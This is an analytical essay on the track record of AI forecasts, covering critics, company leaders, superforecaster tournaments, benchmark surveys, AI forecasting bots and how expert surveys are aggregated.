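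In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's success with major open problems. According to Todd, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had no faulty product to point to in this case, and he was wrong about the capability. Many people more optimistic about AI would have agreed with him at the time. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

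Schmidt invests in AI companies, so anyone who ignored forecasters with money at stake would have ignored his forecast, one of the few that were correct. A month later he co-wrote a *New York Times* essay that criticised Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI, so he was not simply a promoter.

In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, did not dispute the results but complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the system failed, so nobody could tell whether the ability would carry over outside mathematics. Both the complaint about disclosure and the concern about carrying over were reasonable, and METR's weak results on tasks that call for judgement give some support to the latter.

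In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes a habit that makes such critics hard to score. When AI does something they had said it couldn't do, they claim that nobody ever denied it could, then name another achievement that really would change their minds. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago, even his most sceptical colleagues would have called AI solving Millennium Prize problems a good time to panic.

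Marcus has moved his objections from whether AI could solve the problems to whether the ability is general, which resembles this habit. But unlike most commentators, he also offers bets with dates, which makes him easier to refute than critics who never commit themselves. At the end of 2024 he set out ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027, in a wager with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

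### Who volunteers a date

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for the influence of self-interest in a much larger set of predictions. Their database contained 257 statements about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year.

They tested two popular jokes about AI researchers. The first is that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected this idea because, of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong during their career. They found some support for this one, since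 about a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost the same pattern of answers, and that both groups resembled 15 old predictions that had already failed, but the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. People have often cited it as proof that experts know nothing about when AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the error, which Armstrong and Sotala both acknowledge. The column they had read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

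Armstrong then redid the analysis with proper groups. The table combines his figures with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
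| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

People who work on AGI or write about the future for a living have the most to gain from predicting a date about twenty years off, and they were the most likely to do so. This is what we would expect if the fourth view were right, but there are two innocent explanations. People who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it, and people who work on it may know more about it. We can't distinguish between these explanations with the data, and some of the groups are very small.

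Comparing surveys with public statements is a better way to measure the effect of an audience, because surveys include people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to expect public statements to be earlier. People like to publish opinions that others don't share, and those who expect AI within ten years have more reason to write about it than those who expect it in a hundred. If several people write books about life in 2050, those who expect human-level AI by then will mention it and those who expect it later will probably leave it out, so a reader who collects their predictions will find only early ones. The database had the same fault, since it recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

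In a rough comparison, AI Impacts found that survey answers typically put human-level AI about a decade later than voluntary predictions by similar people, and up to two decades later. So who chooses to speak distorts the public record, even if nobody exaggerates. The distortion may have made the record more accurate. If human-level AI arrives near the dates that leading forecasters now give, the voluntary predictions will have been closer than the survey answers.

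### Predictions that a publication graded itself

The State of AI Report is a yearly review of the field led by Nathan Benaich, a venture investor who, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, acknowledges conflicts of interest. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, which the next edition grades. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 graded so far, of which 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

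| Label | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score, counting partials as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 3 | 68% |
| Policy | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Research | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| All others | 7 | 2 | 5 | 57% |

Research predictions are mostly about capability. Industry predictions are the closest to product forecasts, though some concern start-ups raising money. Over eight years the team did about equally well on both, but its results changed over time. In the predictions made up to 2023, industry had six hits, one partial and no misses, while research had seven hits, two partials and five misses. In the two rounds since, research had three hits and a partial, while industry had one hit and three misses. Four predictions of each kind are too few to prove anything, but the team has recently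 been better at predicting what AI would do than what people would buy.

One of the team's recent wrong predictions about industry goes against what an investor's interests would suggest. In 2024 the team predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because companies would struggle to find customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The team was probably right to doubt the product, but those doubts were not enough to predict what other investors would do.

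The overall score of 57% is hard to interpret. Benaich's team choose events that would be surprising, and State of AI Report explains that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". This is sensible when writing for readers, and it is also the incentive that the fourth view describes. The team don't state probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they expected to be right 57% of the time.

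The grading is also generous in places. The team predicted in 2021 that a small model would match the best score on an image recognition benchmark with a tenth of the parameters. It counted this as a hit, though the model scored slightly lower and had about a fifth of the parameters. The team also promises never to edit a prediction after publishing it. But according to its scorecard, it widened a prediction about an AI company acquiring a chip maker to include companies that build their own chips, and then marked it as a hit. The team does publish the evidence readers need to find these problems. The full text of one of its predictions for 2027 is "AGI 2027", which will be difficult to grade.

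### What company leaders promised

Leaders of AI companies have the strongest financial reasons to predict rapid progress. Most of the dates they gave have either passed without the predicted event happening or not arrived yet.

| Forecast | Made | Result by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any one human, probably around the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Missed |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: the first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
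| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Missed for code in general |
| Musk: digital superintelligence in 2025, or in 2026 "for sure" | 2025 | Not by early December 2026 |
| Anthropic: AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Open |
| Altman: AGI probably before Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029 | 2025 | Open |
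| Musk: AI superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027 | August 2026 | Open |

Whether Amodei's forecast about code came true depends on what he meant. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts with verdicts, marks it false "in the relevant sense", on the grounds that the number of lines is a poor measure of who did the work. One reader questioned whether Amodei had meant anything more than the number of lines. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some of its customers. He also had some control over the result, because he runs a company that can decide to have AI write its code.

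Musk's forecasts look worse when compared with each other. As Marcus points out, Musk expected AI to surpass any human by the end of 2025 and now expects something similar by the end of 2027. In the 28 months between the two statements, the predicted date became 24 months later. The newer forecast is more demanding in one way, since it covers everything that can be done on a computer. But someone who heard only Musk's latest date would always think the event was less than two years away. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars both times and got no reply.

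The Anthropic forecast had a different audience, the US government. It appeared in the company's March 2025 recommendations, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Altman's and Amodei's other forecasts from that year also gave much earlier dates than most experts did, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported.

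These forecasts have still been more useful than their record of missed deadlines suggests. Todd reckons that anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen would have done well over the past year and a half. By that rule, Amodei's forecast about code should have come true between June 2025 and September 2026. The rule is much less precise for distant events, and turns Anthropic's "late 2026" into any time up to the middle of 2030.

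Being late by a factor of up to three is a smaller error than many independent experts made. The surveyed researchers' forecast of 27 years for a Millennium Prize problem was nine times too long. Company leaders may do better partly because they see unreleased models. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026, for example, came from a model that nobody outside the company could use. So the people with the strongest reasons to exaggerate are also among the best informed, and a listener who corrects for their exaggeration without allowing for their knowledge will be too sceptical.

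The leaders' advantage seems smaller for AI's effects on the economy. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* reports that Altman recently admitted he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. An executive who sees a model early learns what it can do, but very little about how fast other companies will reorganise around it.

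### Forecasters with nothing to sell

If audiences cause the errors, people without an audience should be more accurate, and they should overestimate about as often as they underestimate. The leaders' forecasts were mostly too early and Marcus was too sceptical about mathematics, which both fit this view. But the same selection of forecasts shows that people with little to gain can also miss in either direction. An anonymous account in *2025 in AI predictions* expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%.

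Respondents to the AI Digest survey did not need to impress investors or protect a reputation for scepticism. They were close on most benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that their median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges on which the best score was 82%.

Some people have erred against their apparent interests. A forecast of rapid progress would have suited Cotra's work, yet in January 2026 she predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she decided within months that the prediction had failed, though she found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast. Its predictions may have brought welcome attention,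 but making errors so easy to check would be an odd choice for anyone who wanted only attention.

Superforecasters are the hardest case for the fourth view, since they earned that name through accuracy in tournaments and have good reason to protect their reputation. By Todd's count, they and the general public underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, while company leaders, who had billions of dollars at stake, were only a little too optimistic.

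## Are near-term AI forecasts accurate, and do good short-run forecasters see further?

Superforecasters came near the bottom of Todd's ranking, but they should have come near the top if forecasting skill were general. They earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon. Several panels have now forecast AI under fixed rules, so we can check what people got wrong, by how much, and whether those who did well on short-run questions deserve more trust on long-run ones.

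### Benchmark scores

Superforecasters were already underestimating AI in 2021. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind about two benchmarks: MATH, a set of problems from secondary school math competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters expected the best MATH score to be about 13% in June 2022 and thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%.

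The forecasters had reason to predict a score of 13%. The best MATH score was about 7% when the benchmark came out, and its makers had found that scores rose very slowly as models got larger. The forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer to double, but they rose about thirteenfold.

Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower still, although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he seems to have corrected himself after only one bad miss.

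The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began just as Steinhardt's contest ended. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results.

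| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four surprises reflect the same improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Still, the superforecasters' predictions for MATH and MMLU had already been too low once.

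The experts were more accurate on AI but not overall. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. One reason may be that the experts generally expected more technological progress than the superforecasters, which helped them on AI but hurt them on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

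Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat either of the effortless baselines, no change and the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. (The participants did know something. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.)

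The AI Digest survey of 2025 gives a more flattering picture of short-range forecasting. Epoch AI's figures include these:

| Question | Level when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts' level) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
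| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the actual score than an assumption of no change. It was nearly exact on two and clearly too low on Cybench. The miss on SWE-bench Verified was larger than it looks, because points are harder to gain near the top of the scale. The forecast there implied odds of solving a task that were about 1.7 times too high. On OSWorld, the forecast missed by nearly twice as many points, but the error in odds was similar, at about 1.8 times too low.

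The respondents were an unusual group who mostly found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. People who expect rapid progress will look skilful in a year when it happens, and one year can't show whether they would also have predicted a slowdown.

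A panel with more distinguished members forecast the same subject less accurately. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most panellists, yet the score passed 32% a year early and had almost reached 97% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems, was 23% at the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average. The best score was already 53% by the end of 2025.

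Most of the panel also expected the METR time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd predicted six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and thinks that is on track.

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of that year than most LEAP panellists later expected for the end of 2026. The two groups may have started from different scores, but the simplest explanation is that only AI Digest's respondents already believed in fast progress.

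Scoring only the typical panellist hides the members who predicted more of this. According to Tetlock and Karger, about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Revenue, jobs and other effects

Epoch AI considered revenue the most striking miss in the AI Digest survey and checked whether people had misread the question. The question was about annualised revenue (the current rate of income, expressed per year), not the total for 2025. A fast-growing company's total for the year is lower than its annualised revenue at the end of that year, so confusing the two would have lowered the forecasts. But of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant the annualised figure and only two clearly meant the total. The survey's starting figures were also annualised, so anyone who multiplied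 them by an expected growth rate would have produced an annualised forecast.

LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had already reached $100 billion in July. The superforecasters' estimate was too low, as the survey's was, but by a smaller margin. Todd forecasts $225 billion for the leading AI companies, which is the only one of his forecasts that he thinks might be too high.

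Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament also underestimated the cost of training AI. According to Planned Obsolescence, both superforecasters and experts expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023 the blog itself forecast that the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little. The superforecasters, who were more cautious, had persuaded the experts to make their forecasts less accurate.

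Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This is weak evidence that they understood how slowly firms adopt technology, because someone who expects little change in anything would have made the same forecast. The panel's other answers suggest that kind of caution. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd's forecast is better evidence of understanding, since he expected fast progress in capability but also expected the economy to carry on much as usual for a while.

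Respondents to the AI Digest survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same change in model autonomy (roughly, the ability to act and improve without people), and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose, and the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The ratings depend on OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities, so forecasting them well also required some insight into the company.

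### What the written reasons show

Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents gave, a few dozen in the case of Cybench. Many wrote that the tasks looked hard and chose a number without extrapolating from the benchmark's past scores. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would invite scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and they overestimated the companies' reluctance to publish.

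On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned better but still forecast too high a score. They wrote that coding suits models trained to reason, that companies compete for high scores on this benchmark, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI agrees with these points and doesn't know why the score stopped at about 81%. It estimates that 5% to 10% of the questions are faulty, and between them, models had solved 87% of the problems.

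Some people didn't check whether their forecasts were possible. The theoretical maximum on RE-Bench is about 1.82, yet some forecasts were higher.

When forecasting the biological and chemical danger rating, many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat. They were probably right, but this did not rule out a "high" rating, because OpenAI's rule also let a model qualify by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. GPT-5.2 seems to have qualified that way.

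Todd traces his own errors to two habits. The first was splitting the difference between a fast trend and a slow one. Suppose the fast trend implies a METR time horizon of 16 hours and the slow one implies 4. A forecast of 8 hours will be wrong by a factor of two if either trend continues, whereas picking the wrong trend would make him wrong by a factor of four. Forecasting 8 is therefore a sensible hedge if he must give a single number, but it describes his beliefs poorly. If he thinks the trends are equally likely, he should put most of his probability near 4 and 16 and little near 8. He should also move toward 16 as soon as results start to fit the faster trend better. Todd says he had made that correction by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

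The second habit, reading scores as if each percentage point were an equal step, explains little of the recent surprise on FrontierMath. The best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. Adding the same number of points in 2026 gives 57%, and multiplying the odds by the same factor gives 60%. The best score had reached 94% by September. Both calculations assume that progress continued at its 2025 pace, but it sped up.

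A forecaster who gets the trend wrong can still capture the outcome by giving a wide enough range. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, invited readers to write their predictions down, because many people he spoke to had very confident opinions and would have been equally confident five years earlier. The scored ranges partly support his suspicion that people are overconfident. The outcomes of three of Todd's five LEAP forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and AI was far ahead of the other two forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, the ranges for revenue were much too narrow and those for FrontierMath were about right. People seem to be overconfident mainly about quantities growing faster than any they have seen before, which include many of the important ones in AI.

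### Does short-run skill carry over?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped to learn from the resolved questions whose long-term forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy on those questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

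This result compares forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-range estimates, not with the accuracy of those estimates, so it doesn't show that short-run skill is useless at long range. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%. Three good forecasters estimate 4%, 5% and 6%, and three bad ones estimate 1%, 5% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so skill and estimated risk are uncorrelated, yet the bad forecasters' average error is four times as large. A correlation would appear only if the bad forecasters' estimates were mostly too high or mostly too low. In practice, nobody can calculate these errors because nobody knows the true risk.

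Weak measurement could also hide a real relationship. When a test measures skill with a lot of noise, the correlation it shows is smaller than the true one:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test).

Reliability here means how strongly people's scores on one set of questions would correlate with their scores on another, similar set. This version of the formula assumes the risk estimates contain no noise. If the reliability of the 38 questions were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero with 169 people. The real reliability may be higher, but many of the questions were about rare events that nearly everyone expected not to happen, which do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

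Short track records can even favour the wrong forecasters. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a large catastrophe. A forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect record until the first catastrophe, which takes fifty years on average to arrive. The chance of no catastrophe is 94% over three years and 82% over ten, so a three-year record like the tournament's will nearly always favour the forecaster who is wrong about the risk.

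The most accurate participants did not consistently favour low or high estimates of long-run risk, so their records can't settle the dispute. This undermines the common argument that a high estimate can be dismissed because forecasters with excellent records gave lower ones. The answer also depends on which good forecasters one asks. Sempere's own group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its study of existential risk.

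A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 essay, gives more specific reasons to put little weight on the superforecasters' long-range views of AI: they gave those views in 2022, before ChatGPT; their forecasts of computing power were very wrong; they didn't seem to know much about AI; and their track record was in near-term politics. The last reason applies to any superforecaster, but the others could be fixed by asking again with better-informed people. LEAP has tried something close to this, and its superforecasters still underestimated AI progress.

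The AI Digest survey allows a narrower test, since it also asked respondents when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who expected this by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups scored about equally well. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

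A year of results can favour one view over another only if the views predict different results. Suppose one group expects 45% on a benchmark and another expects 35%, each give or take about 12 points. A score of 40.7% is only 1.05 times as likely on the first view as on the second, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Forecasters also disagree about how well high benchmark scores predict performance on real work. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects to wait decades, differ largely on this question, so they could make identical forecasts for every score in the survey and still disagree about 2035.

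Matthews argues the opposite in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He says that people who worried about AI more than a decade ago deserve more attention, partly because their community includes some startlingly good short-run forecasters. His examples are Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came third and fourteenth among the survey's 421 respondents. Their results show that long-run worry about AI is compatible with short-run accuracy. They are weaker evidence that worried people forecast more accurately, because three quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, so most of the people Cotra and Wildeford beat were worried too.

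Skill at forecasting one subject may also fail to carry over to another, even over the same time horizon. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters built their reputations by taking exponential trends seriously when others thought the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo expects politics, culture and the economy to increasingly shape what happens with AI, and in those areas extrapolating a trend is often impossible or gives the wrong answer. If Nardo is right, a forecaster's record of predicting benchmark results should count for less each year, even if the forecaster gets no worse.

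### What 2030 could show

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the general difficulty as slow feedback and proxies for long-run outcomes that are hard to find. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. The same people will then have scores for forecasts of up to three years and up to eight, so their accuracy over the two ranges can be compared directly, which isn't possible with the 2100 questions.

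One of those questions is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better, because they gave it nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. A "no" would barely favor the superforecasters, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%, a ratio of only about 1.1.

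Other questions cover spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and the cost of green hydrogen. This variety helps because a link between short-run and medium-run accuracy on AI alone could come from a single opinion. A participant who was enthusiastic about AI in 2022 did well on the benchmark questions and may do well again in 2030 without being a generally skilled forecaster. A better test would be whether people who did well on the early questions about nuclear weapons or energy also do well on the later ones about AI.

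Most forecasts gave disaster by 2030 a very low probability, so if no disaster occurs, forecasters who said zero will again score best on those questions. These eight-year forecasts also cover a much shorter period than forecasts to 2100.

LEAP can also show which forecasters changed their minds after the surprises of the past year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first question that the panel has repeated, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Steinhardt's second attempt in 2022 suggests that who changed their minds may be more revealing than who was right first.

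### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-run questions, so they could help test whether that skill carries over to long-run ones. They reached this level sooner than some well-known forecasters expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, recounts a 2025 podcast in which Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute extended a straight line through past scores on ForecastBench, its benchmark for AI forecasters, and projected that AI would match top humans in November 2026.

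By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts date from 2024, so improving systems were being compared with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, and the institute had acknowledged the problem, but it doesn't apply to contests on the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and bots answer the same new questions.

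Metaculus compares a team of bots with a team of professionals by dividing the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. In spring 2025, the bots scored −20 against ten professionals, which on a yes-or-no question means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The gap was −1.25 in early 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Wilson (2026) reported a gap of −0.26 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, far too small to distinguish from zero, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

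Even skilled forecasters who follow the subject closely were surprised. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) admits that a year earlier he doubted whether language models were the right tool for forecasting. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

The new AI forecasters offer some discouraging evidence on whether skill carries over. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. He adds that AI forecasters, like the best human ones, have underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September.

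Some experts don't think there is anything to explain, according to Alexander. Events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single one proves little, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to dismiss. If the benchmark surprises of 2021–22, 2022–25 and 2025–26 had been independent one-in-ten events, the chance of all three would have been one in a thousand. They weren't independent, but the later forecasters could have learned from the earlier misses, and most apparently did not learn enough.

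One possible cause is the rule, which Metaculus includes in its instructions to its own bots, that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most of the site's questions, about two thirds of which resolve "no". But any forecaster, human or machine, who learned the rule on those questions would tend to expect too little from AI.

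AI forecasters have practical advantages over people as test subjects. Researchers can ask the same system thousands of questions about events a week to ten years away, at little cost. Human forecasters get tired and remember their earlier answers, and the members of a panel change over time.

Ordinary models can't be given the quickest test, which is to forecast a past year, such as 2020 as if it were 2010, because they have read what happened next. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that told models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes. Their Brier scores still differed by 52% from those of models that really didn't know. A valid test would need a model trained only on text from before the chosen date, which might forecast too poorly to be worth studying.

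Games avoid this problem. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a single change. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and see the whole range of outcomes. The same method could show whether the systems that best predict the next ten turns also best predict the next two hundred. But a game's rules stay the same throughout, so a positive result would be weak evidence about forecasting a technology that speeds up its own development. To test that, someone would have to store today's best systems unchanged, record their forecasts for a series of future dates and score them as those dates arrive. The first scores on five-year questions would be available at the end of 2031.

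## How researchers' forecasts of distant milestones have turned out

Researchers have been answering surveys about distant AI since the early 1970s, so the dates in some long-range forecasts have already passed. In 1972 the British computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American researchers when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. They could choose 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years. In the results, which Michie published in 1973, almost nobody had chosen 5 or 10 years, and the rest were split about evenly among the other three options. The 20-year forecasts were wrong. Whether the 50-year forecasts were right depends on what counts as adult intelligence, because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, could write like an educated adult but couldn't run an errand.

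Later surveys had the same difficulty when they asked only about a general ability. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Nobody can score those answers yet. The best evidence comes from surveys that also ask about narrower tasks, many of which AI has since done or failed to do.

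### How the AI Impacts surveys work

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run such a survey four times, with nearly identical questions. She had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and over 1,000 in December 2024, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 round, offered each $50, and got answers from 15% of those it could reach.

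People who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace tried to limit this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". She could measure one bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invited author, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and they expected human-level machines about 11 years earlier than the others.

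Each respondent forecasts four tasks, so about 250 people forecast each one. One person's three pairs of a year and a probability might be a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The smooth curve that Grace's team fits to them is a gamma curve, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, so it supplies a probability for every year. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability for year *t*, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on up to *n* people, the combined forecast is

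F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a respondent's three points but usually not all three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some curves fit badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he used more flexible curves that passed through every point, the combined forecast barely changed.

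The method of averaging matters more. If three researchers give 2%, 10% and 90% chances that AI will do something by 2040, the mean is 34%, although two of the three think it very unlikely. The median is 10%. A few enthusiasts raise the mean for early years, and a few doubters lower it for late years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better. Averaging the years people give, rather than the probabilities, produces useless results. When researchers gave a date for even odds that machines could do every job, their mean answer was about 784,000 years away because a few people entered enormous numbers, while the median was 70 years.

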